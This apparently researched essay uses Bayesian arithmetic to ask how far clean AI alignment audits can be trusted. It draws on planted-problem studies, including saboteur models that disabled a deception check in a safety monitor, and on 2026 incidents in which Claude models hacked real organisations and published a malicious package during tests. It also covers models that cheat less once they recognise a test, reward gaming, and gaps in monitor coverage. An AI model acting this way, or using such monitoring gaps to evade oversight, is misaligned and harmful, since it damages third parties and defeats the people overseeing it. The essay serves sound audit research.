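Methods that examine a model's internals find things that its text leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training improves both copies until the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

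An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In other cases, the explanations indicated that the model recognised a test (evaluation awareness), although its text did not mention one. An audit of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken reasoning about how the model's work would be graded.

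The researchers could confirm the explanation for the Russian answers by finding the faulty data, but there is no similar evidence to find for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether an explanation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanations changed as expected. The explanations indicated evaluation awareness more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often once the researchers had made the tests more realistic.

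If the explanations mention a test more often in tests than in real conversations, that is good evidence that the method detects evaluation awareness some of the time. A clean result should then lower the probability of evaluation awareness at least slightly, but the evidence does not show by how much. Suppose the explanations mention a test in 30% of tests and almost never in real conversations. These figures could arise if the model recognises every test and the method misses 70% of these cases, or if the model recognises only 30% of tests and the method misses none.

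The explanations also contain mistakes. For example, an explanation of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king the text does not mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that appears on several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so the researchers look mainly for repeated themes. This reduces false alarms but presumably also lowers sensitivity, because a real sign of deception that appeared on only one token would look like a mistake.

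Auditors could estimate how much they miss by having two teams search the same activations with different methods and comparing the teams' lists, as with the two proofreaders. But methods that read the same layer probably make correlated errors, as the hearing tests did. The estimate would also leave out any problem that the inputs never activated.

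## Testing AI audits on models with planted problems

An alignment audit is a systematic search of an AI model for hidden or unwanted goals and behaviour. Auditors talk to the model, set up situations that tempt it to misbehave, and sometimes search its internal features or read its training data. To learn how often audits find a problem, researchers have deliberately trained problems into models and asked auditors who don't know the details to find them. Overall detection rates so far range from 13% to 100%, depending on the auditor, the model and what counts as finding the problem.

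### Four teams and one hidden goal

AI companies often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model, a second AI that has learned to imitate people's ratings of answers. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

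Four teams then investigated the model. Partway through, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

One researcher on the most successful team took 90 minutes to find features connected with reward-model errors, and those features led to the documents that had taught the model about the errors. Anthropic later found the same documents with an ordinary search of the training data for similar text. The other two successful teams also relied on finding these documents, and Anthropic warns that real problems may not come with a small set of documents that explains them.

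Because all four teams audited the same model, the result shows how much the teams differ, but not how many kinds of problem they would miss. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game tested whether they could diagnose a fault, not whether they would have reported a clean result if they hadn't known.

### AI auditors

An AI auditor can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an AI investigator that solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. So if "many" means much more than four, either the copies tended to fail together or the pooling step often failed to pick out the right answer when a copy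 had found it. The 42% may also be too high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator.

Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for an already named behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so rerunning the agent would help less than the 88% suggests. A red-teaming agent, which looks for anything worrying in hundreds of parallel conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours. But a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so its sensitivity depends on the reviewer's attention.

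### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Neither version of the hidden-goal game included a model without a planted problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. The researchers tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to evade an audit. When a user asked one of these saboteurs to repair a crashing safety monitor, it changed the code so that the monitor no longer checked for deception.

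The audit began with Petri, an automated auditor. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and plays every part except the tested model's, and another scores the tested model's behavior. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each of the two benign models a probability below 50%.

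The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur, the one researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. It had almost always flagged the other two's sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more in general than Anthropic's released Claude models, so the saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. Bowman caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

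### How much three out of three shows

If the tests are independent, an audit with a sensitivity of only 37% would still find three planted problems out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³). Finding all three therefore gives a lower limit of 37% on the audit's sensitivity, at 95% one-sided confidence. The table gives the corresponding lower limits for other results.

| Planted problems found | Lowest sensitivity compatible with the result |
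|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (automated auditor alone) | 2% |
| 3 of 3 (with Bowman) | 37% |
| 7 of 10 (red-teaming agent) | 39% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

Nobody has obtained the last two results, which are included to show how many tests it would take to establish a high sensitivity. The figure of 29 tests is the same as the one engineers use for crack detection. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker, since two correct answers about benign models are compatible with a specificity as low as 22%.

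The 37% is a limit, so it is not the sensitivity people should expect. If they thought every sensitivity equally likely before the test, then after k successes in n tests the mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three out of three gives 80%, and one out of three gives 40%. For a single later audit, only the mean matters. With a 10% prior probability of a problem and no false alarms, a clean result would leave

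0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

for the audit with Bowman, and 6.3% for the automated auditor alone. At the 37% limit, the posterior would be about 6.5%.

These figures depend on the three saboteurs being independent tests, but all three came from the same Claude model and were audited by the same person. If they were easy to find for the same reason, three successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In the extreme case they count as one success, and the lower limit falls from 37% to 5%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, since one saboteur was much easier for the automated auditor to find than the other two. Bowman also knew that some of the five models might be saboteurs, whereas auditors who have seen a long run of harmless models may look less carefully, as the inspectors of Flight 232's engine disc may have done.

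### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more planted problems in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which produced 56 models. Each model learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrated it or from documents that described it, and then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of every run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

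| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the results of Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| Conversation and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity to make it more truthful. It made the investigator's results worse, because models often falsely admitted to misconduct and the investigator pursued these leads. Text continuation worked best, but only when another AI model wrote the openings and ran them in batches. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of runs, and its success rate was about the same as with ordinary conversation alone. The batches worked especially well on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above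 80%.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. If these success rates were sensitivities, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a problem to 5.1% in the first case and 8.0% in the second.

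Success also varied greatly between behaviours, which limits the value of repeating an audit. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be either of these, one run has a 60% chance of finding it. Five runs would miss it about 11% of the time, almost always when it is the habit of agreeing. If each behaviour had a 60% chance of being found in each run, five runs would miss it only 1% of the time.

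A change of method would help more. With Petri's results, the investigator found the habit of agreeing in 41 of 64 runs and the concern for animals in 37. One run with Petri's results and one without would miss 15% of these two behaviours if the misses were otherwise unrelated, compared with 27% for two runs of conversation alone. Petri's results thus look valuable here even though they lowered the overall success rate. (Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to show a contrast, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

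### Ten guesses and a clean result

AuditBench's investigator could never report a clean result, because it had to submit ten guesses about every model. Its 35.5% therefore can't be used in the formula as the sensitivity of an audit. If it were, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a problem to 6.7%, or to 4.5% using the best tool's 58.0%.

A real auditor has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to report. Some of the investigator's correct guesses may have been ninth on the list and based on very little evidence. If only half of them were strong enough to report, the sensitivity would be 18%, and a clean result would leave an 8.4% probability of a problem. Guesses can also be right by luck. An investigator that learned nothing could list flattery, self-promotion and eight other common faults. If such a list were right 10% of the time, a success rate of 35.5% would mean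 the investigator had learned the answer in only about 28% of runs.

AuditBench can also understate an audit's sensitivity, because an auditor may notice a problem but misidentify it. One planted behaviour makes the model increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Investigators read descriptions of its growing enthusiasm and mistook it for sycophancy, which counted as a failure. In a real audit, they would still have reported a problem, and someone might then have worked out what it was.

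All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate either. An auditor who reported all ten guesses would raise an alarm about every model, including any without a planted problem. To measure the sensitivity of an audit that can end in "nothing found", researchers would have to add models without planted problems and let the investigator report that result. Treutlein and colleagues did roughly this, but with only five models.

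### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Even a perfectly measured sensitivity applies only to the planted problems. If natural problems are harder or easier to find, the measured figure will be wrong for them. This is called spectrum bias, and it also occurs when doctors try a blood test only on patients with advanced cancer.

Planted problems are probably too easy to find. Researchers usually create them by briefly training a finished model on material about one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the originals. The differences revealed the purpose of the training, even on text unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues call these traces "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data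 and goals. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their own models easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely.

The saboteurs were also overt. One referred to its "hidden goal" in its private reasoning, and all three sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only does slightly worse work than it could to be much harder to detect, because each poor answer looks like an honest error. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the automated auditors did not do effectively. Audits would also miss a model that recognised every audit and behaved well in it.

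In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model would get through all of Anthropic's evaluations undetected if it learned certain fairly simple strategies in training without anyone noticing. He says a test with a planted problem confirms this.

In other ways, planted problems may be too hard to find. The AuditBench models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A natural problem would be equally well hidden only if something in ordinary training had taught the model to hide it. Some planted behaviours appear only in rare circumstances. One model gives nothing but praise to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. A natural tendency that affects many conversations would be easier to notice. The saboteurs' general misbehaviour also partly hid their sabotage, which would have stood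 out in one of Anthropic's released models.

### Later work on how problems take hold

Two studies from later in 2026 tested how much the method of planting matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train three harmless quirks into small open models. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method; AuditBench had no such adjustment. They then searched for the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity, including activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

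The oracles' answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The figure was 10.8% in models where the researchers had worked the quirk into one stage of ordinary training, and 16.3% in models that had picked up a quirk by learning from another model's answers. Mixing unrelated material into the training, which Minder and colleagues had recommended to make such models more realistic, did not reliably make quirks harder to find.

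For a serious problem that arises in ordinary training, the 10.8% is probably a better guide than the 41.1%. But it covers only one tool, one late stage of training, and models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Szablewski and colleagues expect problems that enter earlier to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a problem can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Of two models with the same planted quirk at equal strength, one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation and the other answered normally. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the altered model still has its general knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and internal activity still look natural.

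They planted medical biases about patients' race, gender or age and audited 163 of the resulting models. The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. When it had no tools for looking inside the model, its success depended strongly on how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Racial biases left clearer signs in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but gender biases left fainter signs in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These correlations do not establish what caused the difference, but they suggest that making planted problems more realistic will not always make them harder to find, so no single correction factor would turn a measured sensitivity into a realistic one.

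Auditors can instead keep separate figures for separate kinds of problem, as doctors can for the stages of a cancer. Suppose the 10% prior consists of 1% for an overt saboteur, 5% for a problem like the hardest ones in AuditBench and 4% for a model that misbehaves only when it rules out being tested. If the audit's sensitivities to these are 80%, 22% and zero, a clean result leaves an 8.3% probability of a problem, compared with 2.2% if the sensitivity were 80% for all three. About half of the 8.3% comes from that last kind of model. These three priors are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real proportions.

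### The same tool in different hands

An audit's sensitivity can also change with the auditor's instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri on two ordinary models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no planted problems. Among other behaviours, they looked for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible programming tasks. Petri's judges scored it from 1 to 10.

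In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of how the model had behaved in a related test. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only a short summary of that test, so the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from knowing better what to look for. The score fell when the auditor had a real software project to base its scenarios on, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The researchers found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied, and the increase did not recur when they described reward hacking differently.

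A score of 1.3 could mean that the model rarely cheats in realistic settings, or that the auditor became worse at creating situations where the model would cheat. These explanations have opposite implications for how much to trust a clean result. In either case, an auditor's sensitivity may be very different under instructions other than the ones researchers used to measure it.

Natural problems that an audit missed test its sensitivity more directly than planted ones, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of some serious problems in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised this concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous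 hidden goals, but METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive that assessment was. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that there could be more. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

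## The 2026 Claude incidents that clean audits had not predicted

In risk reports published in February and August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because audits and monitoring had not found any. Between July and September, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Its audits before release had given no warning of these break-ins.

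### The argument from clean audits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, makes three main claims about the goals of Claude Opus 4.6. The first is that models trained by the company's current methods are relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently, which concerns the prior in Bayes' theorem. The second is the clean result, that the alignment assessment found no evidence of Opus 4.6 pursuing such goals. The third concerns the assessment's sensitivity, and is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this. The company thinks that none of these claims would be enough alone.

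Suppose the prior probability that a model has a dangerous goal is 5%, and the assessment finds 80% of such goals if the model can't hide them and none if it can. After a clean result, the probability of a dangerous goal is 1.0% if a model with such a goal certainly couldn't hide it, 1.5% if there is a 10% chance that it could, and 3.1% if there is a 50% chance.

The prior rests partly on earlier clean results. Anthropic points out that people had used its previous models widely without seeing warning signs of dangerous goals. This record adds little if the same monitoring would have missed the same problem in every model. The company accepts that a model determined never to risk being caught would leave no warning signs, but thinks such a model is very unlikely to appear without some less careful failures first. It also has evidence that doesn't depend on audits. Its researchers needed heavy-handed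 methods to plant the hidden goal that the four teams looked for, and then more training to stop the model confessing.

The February report expresses less confidence about context-dependent misalignment, where a model behaves dangerously only in a narrow set of situations. It assumes that rare forms may exist undiscovered. A test that was not meant to measure alignment had already turned up mildly concerning behaviour that the main assessment would not have led Anthropic to expect.

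The August report covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The evidence for this is that models do badly in tests of whether they can disguise their actions or reason without writing the reasoning down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report itself says many of its other claims depend on this one. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise those tests.

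### Four break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company, so Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents found, and a fourth became known in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

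| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after its own target became unreachable and its attempt to abort the task failed | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
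| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and used a password it stole to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into a neighbouring organisation's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

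The main reason it gives is that its auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. They have since built one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. At Mythos 5's rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of exposing the behaviour. The audit may have been quite sensitive in the situations it covered, but its chance of detecting this behaviour was close to zero because it did not cover the situation that triggered it.

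The 82% probably makes detection look easier than it is, because the researchers designed the exercise after reading the transcript of the real attack, and their automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

The alignment tests had also given a weak warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one was trained on tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for giving up when a task is impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

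None of the models tried to conceal evidence of what they had done. This exposes a weakness in arguing from a model's inability to hide, because a problem can also go undetected when nobody is looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's monitoring work had "missed" evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations afterwards. The attack by the early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January, before the February report cited the lack of warning signs, and Anthropic found it seven months later.

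A monitor can also examine the right evidence and misclassify it. One of Anthropic's offline monitors, later run on the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also a Claude model, treated this as true. When Anthropic ran the monitor without the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

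### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs. But an AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to scan, and it had left out a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That set contained the fourth incident.

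The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known cases gives a lower limit of 47% on the search's sensitivity, at 95% confidence. If every sensitivity was equally likely beforehand, the mean is now 83%. The proofreaders' method estimates that no incidents are left to find. The first search found three incidents and the last found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4/3, or four.

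Both calculations assume that unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones, which is doubtful. All four known incidents involved internet access, which both searches looked for, and came from exercises built by the same partner. If they count as one case instead of four, the lower limit falls to 5% and the mean to 67%. Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the last search, so it would presumably have noticed if the search had missed one.

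The clean result is therefore good evidence against another break-in of the same kind, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of harm. If a model had sabotaged code on a machine with no outside connection, the transcript might well be among the 472 million that the first stage set aside. Reading a random sample of those would hardly help, because by the rule of three, 100,000 harmless transcripts would still be compatible with about 14,000 harmful ones among the rest. It would be more informative to plant altered transcripts, for example of attacks that leave no web address, and count how many the search finds.

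Mowshowitz is sceptical of Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would have revealed severe misalignment. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and that the company noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" The figure somewhat overstates what Anthropic reported, which is only that Claude *could* have had access in those runs. But the question is fair, because six of the runs contained attacks on real organisations, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed those either.

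The August report argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Whether monitoring would do so depends on where the attempts take place. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, one monitor checks all extended reasoning in traffic from the most common agent programs, but only 5% of other extended reasoning that involves tools, and 0.2% of some remaining traffic. If a model made ten attempts, the monitors would have a 40% chance of examining at least one at the 5% rate, and a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. The report concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

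### When the model recognises a test

An audit can cover the right situation and still miss a problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one small test, a single line about testing cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The chance of seeing at least one cheat in five runs is 87% at the higher rate and 30% at the lower one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 8 runs at the higher rate and 42 at the lower.

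Suppose auditors think there is a 50% chance that a model has this habit of cheating, and they see no cheating in five runs. The probability falls to 11% if a model with the habit would not have recognised any of the runs as tests, but only to 41% if it would have recognised them all.

The chance of seeing a cheat also depends on whether recognition varies from run to run. If the model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each run as a test, it cheats in 20.5% of runs on average, and five runs have a 68% chance of showing a cheat. If it instead recognises either all five or none, with equal probability, that chance falls to 59%. Repeating the same test is then also less useful, because half the time the model would recognise every run.

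The August report argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This matters because showing that a well-behaved model acts the same whether or not it recognises a test does little to establish how likely an audit is to detect a dangerous one.

An experiment in the August report supports the objection. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments until it had a strong tendency to cheat for reward. It then cheated significantly less when the prompt presented the task as a test for cheating. The same prompt had made no significant difference before that training. Anyone who had run this check on the original model would have concluded that such prompts don't affect the result.

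In the cybersecurity exercises, the effect seems to go the other way. In every run of the new exercise in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The exercise was indeed a simulation, and the 82% may be higher than the rate would be on systems the model took to be real. But in the real incident, it reached the same conclusion about the actual internet. Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

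It is unclear how far Mythos 5's conclusion guided its actions. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for about 1%. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside its test environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

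Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude apparently believed that its surroundings were simulated. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. Asking the model is not a reliable check either, since Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to a follow-up question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as private.

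### How much one miss should count

A discovered miss should lower the estimated sensitivity by an amount that depends on how much evidence there already was. The next table shows three records with one or four misses added, again treating every sensitivity as equally likely at the start.

| Earlier record | Mean sensitivity before | After one miss | After four misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | 33% | 17% |
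| 3 of 3 found | 80% | 67% | 44% |
| 29 of 29 found | 97% | 94% | 86% |

After n successes and no failures, the mean miss probability is 1/(n + 2). One miss then raises it to 2/(n + 3), which is always less than double, so the posterior after a clean audit also less than doubles. With a 10% prior and the record of three out of three from the test with overt saboteurs, one miss raises the posterior from 2.2% to 3.6%.

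Anthropic's audits fall somewhere between the last two columns. Four models were involved, but they failed in similar exercises from one partner, and the same gap in testing explains why the audits gave no warning. Choosing a row is harder. The first row is the starting point for someone who thinks that planted problems are weak evidence about natural ones.

Counting only the misses would be unfair to Anthropic, because problems that staff catch in time rarely make the news. In February, for example, staff noticed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. They discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks responsible. So the company does find some natural problems, though it found these by monitoring training rather than through a pre-release audit.

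A single average also hides differences between kinds of problem. Anthropic's audits now include the kind of exercise they had lacked, so they should be much better at finding this particular failing. But the miss shows that the old list of test situations had a serious gap, and the company thinks others probably remain. Suppose the audits covered half of all dangerous situations, and the new exercise covers a tenth of the rest. Coverage then rises from 50% to 55%, a small gain compared with how far people may have had to lower their estimates when they learned that coverage was only 50%.

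Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview in April, then raised it modestly to "low" in August. It attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Since Anthropic has not attached numbers to these ratings, nobody can check whether the increase was the right size. If "very low" meant 1%, even a doubling might count as "low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", and found the report's detailed arguments weaker than expected.

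A missed problem also changes what people should have concluded from earlier clean results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure disclosed in the August report. Filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic concluded that similar problems were more likely than it had thought, and it also raised its February rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

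### Known failings or something new?

Anthropic considers the four incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It identifies two failings in them, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had reported milder forms of both before. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords. In the four incidents, the company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempts to evade oversight.

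On this view, the audits found the right problem but underestimated it. If so, the incidents are only indirect evidence about whether audits would find a hidden goal of the kind the risk reports mainly discuss. This view seems mostly right for these four cases. But the people whose systems a model attacks care most about severity, and an audit that calls a model "sometimes reckless" has still missed something important if the model will spend hours breaking into strangers' computers. Familiar failings can also make a dangerous goal harder to spot. Mowshowitz doubts that the first signs of one would look different enough from the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about and tolerates to be noticed.

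In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. According to The Record, the institute said these actions showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" of an extent and severity it had not anticipated, though its own test design was partly responsible. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a developer refused the malicious code the model submitted, and that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute then began searching its old transcripts for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time of the report.

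Anthropic's September assessment leaves out the British incident, which the company planned to examine separately. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the other four incidents. A METR employee had already tested Anthropic's internal monitoring for the August report and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news, but then realised it meant the known weaknesses were worse.
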